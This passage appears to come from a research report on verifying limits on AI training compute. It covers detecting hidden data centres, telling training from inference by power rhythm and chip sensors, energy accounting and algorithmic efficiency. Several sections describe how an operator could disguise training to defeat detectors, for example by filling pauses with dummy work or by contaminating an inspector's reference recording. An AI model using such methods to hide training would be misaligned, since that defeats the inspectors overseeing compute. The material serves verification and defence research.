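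Satellite images are less useful for predicting when a site will be finished. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five American sites to pass 1,000 MW of facility power during 2026. By December 2026 New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene had done so. Microsoft's site at Fayetteville, Georgia, had 636 MW of IT power, or less than 900 MW of facility power even with a generous allowance for cooling and losses. Meta's Prometheus was not among the five largest sites, so it had less than 473 MW of IT power. Both errors were in predicting construction schedules, which companies only partly disclose, so they don't count against Epoch AI's estimates of existing buildings.

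Epoch AI's map has grown quickly, from 13 American sites to 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power, or 19.6 GW with cooling and losses. The smallest are a little under 50 MW. Epoch AI chose to track the biggest sites, so the map doesn't show how small a site a deliberate search could find.

### The 10-megawatt limit

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, tried to answer that question for a treaty that controls every collection of chips large enough to violate it. They divide enforcement into three problems: stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules, ensuring that new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding undeclared sites. For each, they ask at what size the available methods stop working.

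They expect monitoring and chip control to keep working as the relevant sites shrink, but finding hidden sites to become intractable. Inspectors can cut the power to a known site as a last resort. New AI chips depend on a handful of firms, including TSMC, three makers of the fast memory the chips need, and ASML, the only producer of the most advanced lithography machines. Governments could therefore track the chips or, in the worst case, halt production. If they tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden sites only once, when the treaty began.

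Treaty designers have given this problem less attention than the others. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that six included satellite surveillance. The other two contain no method for finding hidden sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 MW, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents, and may miss smaller ones. Their evidence comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres. It recognised every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. With only four smaller sites, missing all of them is also compatible with a true detection rate of up to about half.

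The cooling equipment gives a better reason to believe that detection becomes much harder somewhere near this size. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW AI site therefore has a tall array of towers or a large chiller plant beside a building of only 2,000 square metres, which is unusual for a building that small. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of 18,500 square metres or less have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. At 1 MW the site can use air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel. At 0.1 MW it fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Sharper images would not help much, because the smaller sites have no distinctive exterior features.

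The detection limit depends on heat, so it stays near 10 MW even as chips become more efficient. If efficiency improves 1.4 times a year, a site at that limit could run nearly 20,000 H100-equivalents in two years, up from about 10,000 today.

Rising efficiency therefore matters more for some proposed bans than for others. Of the four proposals that set a figure, one would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, one above 10^25 and two above 10^27. Over 90 days on current hardware, runs of those sizes need about 0.3, 3 and 320 MW. Satellite images already can't be used to enforce the bans at 10^24 and 10^25, so more efficient chips make very little difference to them. At the current rate of improvement, the power needed for a 10^27 run would take about ten years to fall to 10 MW.

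All of this assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten say, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,500 H100-equivalents, which falls within that range. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that putting such a site on the seabed is a comparatively unlikely way to evade a treaty, though the risk is not zero.

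Sales data set a rough ceiling on how much computing power could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had located the sites of only 15% of them but had traced 15.7 million, more than three-quarters, to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China without naming an owner and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, leaving around a million untraced. If each is as fast as an H100, a million chips would be enough for about thirty runs of 10^26 operations at once. This ceiling is loose because the chips probably belong to many unconnected owners. The 15% figure is also out of date. The 13 sites on Epoch AI's map held 2.5 million H100-equivalents when it launched, and the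 five largest sites alone now hold 4.4 million.

### Innocent look-alikes

Finding a site also requires distinguishing it from ordinary buildings that resemble it. Suppose a country has a million commercial buildings and one hidden data centre, and software always recognises the data centre but wrongly flags one in every thousand ordinary buildings. Analysts would receive about a thousand alarms, only one of them real. False alarms increase as the target shrinks, because smaller sites use equipment that is more common in ordinary buildings. Central chillers serve 3% of American commercial buildings, so a search for chillers would flag 30,000 buildings in a million. Packaged air-conditioning units serve 43%, so a search for them would flag 430,000.

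Electricity records have the same weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten compare data centres with other customers whose demand is high and steady. They take the number of data centres from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which estimated 335 to 1,325 worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

| Size of site | Power | Cooling | Data centres worldwide above this size | Other customers with a similar load |
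|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 | Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, cryptocurrency mines, big hospitals and universities |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Between the counts above and below | Hospitals, hotels, large supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 | Millions of mid-size businesses in the United States alone |

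These counts determine how much work a search would take. If ten teams of inspectors each visited one site every working day, they could see 1,325 data centres in about six months. They would need twelve years for 30,000, not counting hospitals or cold stores. The 2023 figures are probably too low now. Pilz and Heim thought that they had missed company-owned and Chinese sites, and Epoch AI's map alone now has 96 AI sites, nearly all far above 10 MW. But a government can rule out the declared sites, so the size of the search depends on how many look-alikes remain.

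Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite data with electricity records, because a building that looks ordinary may still use far too much power for its size. Using both makes a hidden site more likely to be detected, but it helps less with false alarms, because a chemical plant also uses a lot of electricity and has a large cooling system. An analyst needs other evidence to tell a data centre from a chemical plant, such as chip deliveries, fibre-optic cables or the plant's known products. Vibration and noise sensors can help confirm a suspicion, but someone has to place them near the building, so they can't be used to search a whole country.

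### The building boom and private power

The AI building boom adds to the number of look-alikes. Utilities now receive so many requests from data-centre developers that regulators are trying to weed out speculative projects that nobody means to build, as Martucci (2026) reports in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*. In an October 2026 filing about PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, the US Department of Energy argued for continuously tracking whether each large project enters service or is delayed, reduced or cancelled. Its aim was to charge the right customers for new power stations (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). A regulator looking for undeclared sites would need much the same record.

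More construction also brings more scrutiny. Residents who worry about electricity bills and noise now follow new projects closely, and DCD reported in October that a Virginia senator had proposed a three-year moratorium on data centres across the state. Residents ask questions about a new 20 MW building that they would not have asked in 2020. People have much less opportunity to ask such questions in a country without a free press or public planning records.

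The boom helps hide a run inside a known site much more than it helps hide a site. At 60 to 80% average use, about 4 to 8 GW of the 96 sites' combined 19.6 GW is idle at a typical moment. A run at the 10^26 threshold would use a small share of a site like Colossus 2, far less than the error in any outside estimate. Satellites can show a site's capacity, but finding an undeclared run among its many jobs requires information from the operator, the customer or a meter inside.

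Sites with their own generators pose a different problem, because their electricity never passes through a utility's meter. Cleanview counted at least 46 such data centres in America, totalling 56 GW. Most of that capacity must not yet be built, since it is nearly three times the capacity of all 96 sites on Epoch AI's map. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that policies encouraging companies to bring their own power could make off-grid sites seem normal.

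Data centres that generate their own power are much harder to find through electricity records, but they are probably easier to see from above. A gas turbine typically turns a little over a third of its fuel energy into electricity, so a 10 MW data centre with its own turbines releases nearly 30 MW of heat in all, about three times as much as one that buys its power. It also needs a gas supply, exhaust stacks and, in most places, an air-quality permit.

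### Reporting rules for electricity

Better statistics could at least establish how many innocent sites there are. On 27 November 2026 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual survey of data centres with at least 1 MW of IT capacity. It expects about 1,400 responses a year, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), and plans to start in 2027, after a public comment period that ends on 26 January. Campuses whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to report, according to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒.

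In March 2026 EIA began with voluntary pilot surveys of 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area (EIA, 2026). The pilots cover electricity use, cooling and servers. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA added that they also cover on-site generation, which utility records miss, and promised a mandatory national survey. The legal basis for that survey is a 1974 act that, as Warren's office had pointed out, lets EIA demand data from major energy users. The November notice does not say whether companies will have to answer.

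EIA estimates that the United States has 1,400 data centres above 1 MW. If that is about right, the country has more data centres of that size than the 2023 study's highest estimate of those above 10 MW worldwide. The survey would also cover sites that satellites cannot reliably find, including one just large enough to complete a training run at the EU's threshold in 90 days.

The EIA survey has two weaknesses as a detection tool. EIA can survey only the operators it knows about, and the owner of a hidden site would be unlikely to come forward. A 2018 confidentiality law also limits such data to statistical use, so EIA would publish only totals and could not pass individual answers to an AI regulator.

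The survey would be more useful if it could be checked against figures from the utilities. On 1 December Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which, according to 商傳媒, requires EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, on which utilities report their sales. If utilities in a region reported selling much more electricity for computing than the data centres there reported using, the survey would be missing some sites. Economists have used a similar comparison, between reported growth and energy consumption, to question China's economic statistics. Comparing the utilities' figures with the survey would not show where the missing sites were, and a single 10 MW site would be too small to notice in a state's total.

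Grid operators want to know about large computing loads because the sudden disconnection of many megawatts can destabilise the network. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reported that PJM and NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, sent separate proposals to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in November. According to 商傳媒, the commission has since approved a rule requiring utilities to enter customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads. Unlike EIA's published statistics, the register will name specific sites. But a 10^26 run over 90 days on efficient chips needs well under 50 MW.

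The European Union already has a lower reporting limit. Its Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report their energy use and efficiency every year to a European database, which publishes only aggregated figures. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. The Commission has also proposed disclosure rules on energy and water efficiency (DCD, *European Commission proposes energy and water efficiency disclosure rules for data centers*). The 500 kW limit is low enough to include a site that could carry out a 10^25 run, but the exemption leaves out the military sites that a rival government would worry about most.

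### China's mining ban

China's ban on cryptocurrency mining is the closest thing to a real test of these methods. Bitcoin miners run specialised chips around the clock, guessing numbers to earn a reward, so their sites look like data centres to a utility or on an infrared image. In May 2021 China's State Council, its central government, called for a crackdown, and several provinces ordered miners to shut down over the next few weeks.

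The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of Bitcoin mining using the internet addresses from which miners connect to several large mining pools, which split rewards among their members. China's estimated share fell from 44% in May 2021 to zero in July and August, then rose to 22% in September and was 21% in January 2022.

The September share corresponds to about 30 × 10^18 guesses a second. Efficient machines then used about 30 joules per trillion guesses and older ones about 100, so the surviving mining must have drawn roughly 0.9 to 3 GW, equal to 90 to 300 sites of 10 MW each. The estimate depends on a sample of pools and on addresses that do not always show where a machine is. An industry of that size is unlikely to have vanished and returned within two months, so the earlier figure of zero was probably wrong. Cambridge's researchers concluded that many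 miners had kept working in secret.

State-owned companies run China's power grid, so the government had access to electricity records that foreign observers lack. Even so, it did not fully enforce its ban on cryptocurrency mining in the first eight months. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the remaining mining the authorities failed to find and how much local officials chose to tolerate. A treaty partner relying on the government's assurances would have underestimated the power used for mining by a gigawatt or more.

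AI training sites are harder to hide than Bitcoin mines in one respect. Mining machines barely communicate with one another, so an owner can put a few hundred of them almost anywhere, whereas ordinary training methods need thousands of chips with fast connections between them. But the people who tracked Bitcoin mining knew how much of it they had to account for, because the network's total computing speed is public. Nobody has such a total for AI training, and chip sales are the closest substitute.

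Large computing sites are much easier to find when their operators don't hide them. In the United States, for example, EIA identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites. Their combined capacity was about 10,275 MW, and individual sites had up to 500 MW.

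## Telling training from other work by its power draw

Inspectors who know where a data centre is still have to find out what its chips are doing. A site that answers chatbot questions and one that trains an undeclared model can have the same buildings and cooling equipment, and similar electricity bills. But their second-by-second power draw differs, and in 2026 several groups of researchers tested whether that difference could reveal hidden training.

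### The rhythm of synchronous training

A large training run splits each batch of data among thousands of chips. Each chip passes its share through the model, works out how the parameters should change to reduce the error, and exchanges results with the other chips so that they all apply the same update. In this method, called synchronous training, the next iteration starts only when the slowest chip has finished. The chips draw close to full power while they compute and much less while they exchange results, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls about once a second.

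Power draw swings widely during training. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of server power supply, puts the drop for an H100 at about 80% within milliseconds. The average drop over a communication phase is smaller, about 30% in the model of a training site that Ko and Zhu use in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), where computing takes up 55 to 80% of each cycle. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues warn in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* that the swings are growing. Peaks can also exceed what a site was built for. Drew Baglino, whose company makes equipment to manage such fluctuations, told Fortune in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) that a 1 GW facility may use 1.5 GW for a split second.

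Inference has no comparable regular pattern in its power draw. A server that answers users adds and drops requests at every step, so the work per step keeps changing. Separate servers also run independently, so their peaks and troughs largely cancel out.

The rhythm has already appeared on the power grid. Dominion, the main electricity utility in Virginia, recorded its grid for a year and found a power swing that repeated about every 2.5 seconds. Its engineers first took the swing for a stability problem and then traced it to computing workloads, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026), a review of 160 documents on how data centres behave on the grid.

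### Detecting the rhythm at a site's meter

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether one meter on a facility's power supply could detect this rhythm. They had no recordings from a real site, so they simulated the power draw, using Ko and Zhu's model for training and their own for inference. In the standard set-up, one main job took 90% of the computing power, and small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. They used the detector to classify the main job as training or inference.

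The difficulty is that the rhythm drifts. One overheated chip or congested network link slows every iteration until it recovers, so a test for a peak at one fixed frequency soon loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a signal as its frequency wanders. It cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz (cycles per second). The contrast of a frequency is the logarithm of its strength divided by the typical strength in that frame. The detector then looks for the best path through the frames:

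score = (sum of the contrasts along the path − number of frequency steps taken) ÷ number of frames

Each step is 0.0625 hertz. A real rhythm that drifts slowly keeps its high contrast and incurs a penalty for only a few steps. In inference, the strongest frequency jumps at random, so a path that follows it incurs a penalty for many steps. Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm level so that 1% of five-minute recordings without a main training run would exceed it.

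At that setting, the detector found at least 96% of training runs, even with extreme drift, and was within four percentage points of the theoretical best. A fixed-frequency test found 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 59% when it drifted slightly.

The meter need not be specialized, but it must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With a one-second average, detection falls to 32%, because each reading then covers a full cycle of high and low power, and the variation averages out. Billing meters typically record consumption about every fifteen minutes, which is too slow, so a regulator would have to install its own meters.

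One false alarm in every hundred five-minute windows means about three a day at each innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the windows into one test of the whole run, which wrongly flagged 3 of 2,000 simulated innocent days. At that rate, testing the 96 large sites on Epoch AI's map would produce a false alarm about one day in seven. The rate might be higher at real sites, because a persistent background load could trigger many windows in a row.

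They also simulated an operator who knows how the detector works and tries to defeat it. Only one of the eight kinds of disguise they tried could hide a large share of five-minute windows. With the strongest form of that disguise, 13% of runs were still undetected after a full day. In a small experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, a disguised run needed 93% more compute than an honest one to reach the same loss, and 81% more after the operator tuned the training settings. Another version of the disguise needed 267% more compute, and the detector caught every such run within six hours.

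The extra computation needed to disguise training matters for a compute threshold. If the 93% overhead held at large scale, a disguised run would need almost twice as many operations to produce the same model as an undisguised run of 10^26 operations. It would draw about 62 MW for 90 days instead of 32 MW, or 32 MW for about six months. Hiding the rhythm would therefore make the run easier to find by its size or give inspectors more time to notice it. Kimpson and colleagues do not know whether the overhead holds for frontier models, or whether a disguise that needs less computation exists.

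### Loads that look like training, and training that does not

The detector recognises a steady cycle, which sources other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues found that a single Nvidia A100's own power controls created a swing at 0.31 to 0.45 hertz whenever its load varied. Bulk jobs that run a finished model over a long list of documents may also repeat at regular intervals. Gravitational-wave researchers keep a list of the frequencies their instruments produce, and inspectors could do the same for each site. But they would need access to the hardware to draw up the list, and a dishonest operator might learn which frequencies they ignore.

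A site may also be allowed to fine-tune models or train small ones. At such a site, the rhythm of the power draw cannot by itself show that a run has crossed a compute threshold, because it does not indicate how many operations the run has used.

A training run can also lack a visible rhythm. Grid operators dislike large, regular swings in power draw, so engineers are learning to remove them. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta site with 83,000 Nvidia chips, where software keeps the chips busy with dummy calculations during pauses in training. This removed the training pulses from the site's power draw and slowed training by less than 3%. Meta was not trying to conceal training, but its method costs far less than any of the effective disguises that Kimpson and colleagues priced.

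Filling the pauses completely would raise a run's average power draw by 6 to 16%, based on Ko and Zhu's figures. That makes the run slightly easier to find by its size, but it does not help an inspector at a known site, who cannot tell the extra load from ordinary use.

Batteries or other energy stores can smooth the swings without dummy work, by charging during the pauses and discharging during the computing phases. EasyRider would build the store into the racks, so that the power drawn from the grid changes gradually, over tens of seconds. Kimpson and colleagues point out that an inspector could then put the meter between the store and the chips, where the swings are still present. That is simple if one store serves a whole building, but if every rack has its own, the inspector needs sensors inside the racks.

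Grid rules may decide how common smoothing becomes. Southern Company, an American utility group, already caps a facility's swings at 10 MW for frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam. That range covers the detector's whole search band. A run at the 10^26 threshold could probably comply without smoothing, because a 30% swing in a 32 MW run is a little under 10 MW, but a 100 MW run could not. The rule would remove the rhythm mainly from the biggest runs, which are also the easiest to find in other ways.

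The detector may miss some training runs because their iterations are too long. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), a study of the risk to the grid, gives iteration times of one to ten seconds, and a cycle longer than about three seconds has a frequency below the detector's band. Inspectors could use longer frames to search lower frequencies.

The main weakness of the evidence is its artificial recordings. Ko and Zhu based their training model on published measurements, and Dominion's record shows that a computing rhythm can reach the grid. But the false-alarm rate depends on the inference model, which nobody has checked against a real site. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure many chips with an external meter. Until someone does, the 96% is a prediction about a modelled site without smoothing.

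### Sensors closer to the chip

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changing current without touching the wire, around the chip's power cables. They recorded 930 five-second samples, at ten million readings a second, while the chip trained or ran 17 language models and did 25 other kinds of work. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort recordings into categories, told training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy on language models that were not in its training examples.

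Training could be identified by a brief drop in power draw when the chip updates the model's parameters, a step limited by memory speed rather than arithmetic. Inference has no such step. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded training under four kinds of disguise, which reduced training speed by 28 to 69%. For each kind, they tested a classifier trained on the other three. It caught at least 99% of recordings for three of the kinds. For the hardest kind it caught between 48 and 88%, and at least 98% after they added a rule that detects the parameter update specifically.

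Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, needed no extra sensors because they used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic, taken once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, though it mistook about 3% of recordings of other work for training. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% when they gave an opponent the details of an earlier version of the classifier and tested disguises the classifier had never seen. It stayed at 99.6% or above on servers with several chips working together, where data traffic between the chips also helps identify training. That is encouraging, because a run near a legal threshold needs thousands of chips.

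The operator controls the software that produces the readings, so it could report false ones. A government therefore couldn't use the method to check on a rival unless chip makers built in protected counters. But the method could suit a cloud company checking its customers, because customers who rent chips control only their own programs, not the provider's system. Such a company could check its chips section by section and cover most of those that a private developer might rent in secret.

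### Checking a declaration

A classifier that has learned to recognize training can fail when an operator disguises it in a way nobody anticipated. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no examples of training. The operator declares what a chip will do, the inspector records the current while the chip does it, and software raises an alarm whenever later readings differ from that record.

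Kimpson tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of electrical current recordings and a language model of 168 million parameters. The declared work was generating text, reading users' prompts and sitting idle. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training under five kinds of disguise. Kimpson also ran the check continuously over a day of recordings with 188 short episodes of training hidden inside declared inference, the shortest five seconds long. The check caught all of them, typically three seconds after they began, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

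The check depends on the inspector's recording of the permitted work, which Kimpson calls the reference. When he left idle time out of the reference, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which an inspector would notice at once. A worse problem arises if the operator trains during the recording. The software can then classify training as normal and miss it later, without raising false alarms on declared work that would alert the inspector. Contaminating about 5% of the part of the reference that sets the alarm level was enough to hide one kind of disguised training completely.

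Inspectors can test the system by running known training and checking that the alarm goes off. Kimpson found that this exposed some faulty references but not others, since a system can catch open training and still miss disguised training. Inspectors therefore have to control what runs on the chip while the reference is recorded. The recording must also cover several days, because a system using a reference from a few minutes of one day flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

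An alarm in Kimpson's system shows only that the work differs from the declaration. Non-AI computing, such as plain matrix multiplication, set off alarms as readily as training did, so inspectors would have to follow up each one, as nuclear inspectors do when material does not match a state's accounts.

The biggest doubt about the method is whether it scales. One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 3,700 an hour at a site with 32,500 chips. Inspectors could monitor a sample instead. If a hidden run used 3% of the site's chips, 100 coils placed at random would have a 95% chance of monitoring at least one of them, with about eleven false alarms an hour. But an operator who knew where the coils were would keep the run off those chips, so inspectors would have to move the coils without warning. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because more than eight of the 8.8 hours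 were idle time and less than half an hour was declared text generation. The data are compatible with up to six false alarms an hour during inference.

### Why energy does not reveal the number of operations

An inspector who recognises training must still work out whether the run has crossed a threshold. One way is to divide the total energy read from a meter by the energy per operation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how well this works against an operator who declares some work honestly and hides the rest, and concluded that it works "only weakly on its own."

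The energy of an operation is not a constant. On an A100 the number format alone changed it by a factor of 13.5 between 32-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, and the particular numbers being multiplied changed it by nearly two. An inspector has to accept any total that the declared work could explain at its most expensive. An operator who does that work cheaply can spend the difference on something else. The most hidden work that the energy reading cannot rule out is therefore:

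hidden operations = (declared operations × spread in energy per declared operation + uncertainty in the chip's background energy use) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. On the A100, a declared 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, and the least energy-intensive hidden 8-bit operation used 0.51. Suppose the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, measured as the number of 16-bit operations it could perform in the whole period. The range in energy per declared operation could then conceal hidden 8-bit operations equal to 90% of that capacity, and the background uncertainty could conceal another 26%. The total of 116% fits into the remaining 58% of the period because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast.

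This worst case assumes that the operator can make every choice as favourable as possible at once. Kimpson and colleagues also built pairs of real runs that used the same energy, one with hidden work and one without, and hid 41% of the chip's capacity. The true limit lies between the two figures.

Extra information narrows it, as long as each line of the table adds to the ones above.

| What the inspector knows, besides total energy | Hidden work that the meter cannot rule out, as a share of capacity |
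|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again on trusted chips | 0.34 |
| That the hidden work resembles one of two tested kinds of real model computation | 0.071 |
| That the chip was active throughout, which limits its background power | 0.059 |

Lowering the limit to 0.34 requires the inspector to know the chip's clock speed, which changes the energy per operation. No deployable method can yet determine clock speed from outside, and without it the limit stays near 1. The reduction to 0.071 comes from excluding meaningless work, such as multiplying zeros, but it is based on two examples of useful computation.

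Even 0.059 is a lot at a large site. If the figure held for every chip, 6% of what 220,000 H100s can compute in 90 days would be 10^26 operations. Colossus 2 has five times that capacity. Total energy can therefore show that a declaration is grossly false, but not that a large site stayed below the threshold.

### How rising efficiency affects these methods

Better performance per watt makes training runs harder to detect by their total load, because a run draws less power while the detection limit stays near 10 MW. Detecting training by the rhythm of its power draw has no such fixed limit. If the chips at a site become twice as efficient and the site does the same work, the power swings from training and the fluctuations from inference both fall by about half, so the rhythm stands out as clearly as before.

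As a training run draws less power, the swings in its power draw shrink, but the meter's noise does not. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the swings were about a thousand times as strong as the meter noise, measured as signal power in the frequency band. Signal power scales with the square of the swing's size, so a run's power draw could fall about thirtyfold before its swings were as weak as the noise. If efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, that would take about ten years, and by then an inspector could fit a more sensitive meter.

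Measurements from chips also give some reason for confidence that the method will work on more efficient hardware. Rahman and Tajdari's nine chip types ranged from the A100 to Blackwell, and the power needed for a fixed run fell by almost two-thirds over that range. When they trained the classifier on eight types, it still recognised undisguised work on the ninth at least 99.4% of the time.

Efficiency does weaken these methods less directly. As sites gain capacity, a run at the 10^26 threshold takes up a smaller share of each site, and at Colossus 2 it would be only 3%. Kimpson and colleagues' detector found every run they tested, but the smallest took a fifth of a site's load, and nobody has tested 3%. The power swings of synchronised chips would help the inspector, because they add up while those of independent servers partly cancel. Meters on each building or hall would be more reliable,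 since a run that is 3% of the site might be a third of one hall.

The rhythm in power draw may also be fainter on newer chips. Ardestani and colleagues report that Meta's Blackwell chips deliver twice the performance per watt of the H100, and credit part of the gain to faster connections. Faster connections shorten the pauses when power drops.

Efficiency gains weaken energy accounting most, because they come partly from shorter number formats, which widen the range of energy that an operation might use. Nvidia's B300 performs 4-bit operations 5.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones, whereas the A100 only doubles its speed with 8-bit arithmetic. More hidden operations would fit into the same idle time, although few of them may be useful for training.

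All of these methods need a sensor at a site the inspector already knows about, and the operator or a court has to grant access. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a sensor at the chip would also need almost continuous on-site supervision. As chips improve, more training runs will fit into buildings too small for satellites to find reliably, and inspectors can't install a sensor in an undeclared building unless someone finds it another way.

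## Algorithmic efficiency: the same capability from fewer operations

Developers can also shrink a training run by finding algorithms that reach the same capability with fewer operations. Better chips instead reduce the electricity each operation takes. Both help developers train a capable model in a small building, but only better algorithms can bring the run below a legal compute threshold.

### Operations per capability and joules per operation

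Algorithmic efficiency measures how few operations a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Together with performance per watt, it determines how much energy a capability costs:

energy for a given capability = operations needed ÷ operations per joule

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains algorithmic progress with a curve that plots capability against training compute. A better algorithm shifts the curve to the left, so a model needs less compute to reach a given capability and can reach a higher capability with the same compute. "Algorithm" here covers the network's design, the method of adjusting its parameters and, in most estimates, the choice of training data.

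Some software improvements save electricity without saving operations. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the example of FlashAttention, which organises calculations to cut time and energy but leaves the operation count unchanged. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that a measure of progress based on operations also misses the work engineers do to keep utilisation steady as chips get faster. Like better hardware, these improvements reduce a run's power draw or duration but do not move it relative to a threshold.

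Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that regulating compute is appealing because compute is detectable, excludable (governments can restrict access to chips) and quantifiable. Rising performance per watt mainly makes compute harder to detect. Algorithmic progress also makes the amount of compute a weaker guide to a model's capability, because the same number of operations yields a stronger model each year. Ansari lists algorithmic progress among the principal threats to compute regulation.

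### How researchers measure the rate

The older standard estimate is that algorithms improve about threefold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with published scores for predicting text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, a long-used collection of English text. They started from a scaling law:

loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

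N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. They then assumed that algorithmic progress makes a model behave as if N and D were larger, by factors that grow exponentially with the model's publication date, and looked for the growth rates that best fitted the scores. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so adding the growth rates for N and D gives a growth rate for compute.

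Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, which means a yearly efficiency gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. They tested about 90 versions of the equation and chose one that gave good predictions for models left out of the fitting. They also found that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than algorithms had.

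Newer models often use both more powerful algorithms and more compute, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues cite Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting for this could reduce the estimated total gain since 2012 about tenfold. The gain would still be about twofold per year over eleven years.

Loss measures only how well a model predicts text, and much recent progress has come from training after pretraining. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore measured capability by test results. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their method gives each model one capability number and each benchmark one difficulty number, and assumes that a model's score climbs from 0 to 100% along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. This puts a model from 2023 and one from 2025 on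 the same scale even if they never took the same test. They then related capability to compute:

C = k × log F + b

C is capability, F is the number of training operations, k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models that share a training recipe but differ in size, which was possible for three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and the average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

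The result depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models. Estimating k from the original LLaMA family alone gives a factor of 5, while LLaMA 2 alone gives 4 and LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20. The full uncertainty range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no firm reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9.

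*What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) informally estimates the overall rate of algorithmic progress at about 4.5 times a year when reinforcement learning and better data are included, and slightly under 3 times for loss alone. A range of 3 to 6 is therefore reasonable for the years up to 2025, though the true figure could lie outside it.

### The power needed for a fixed capability

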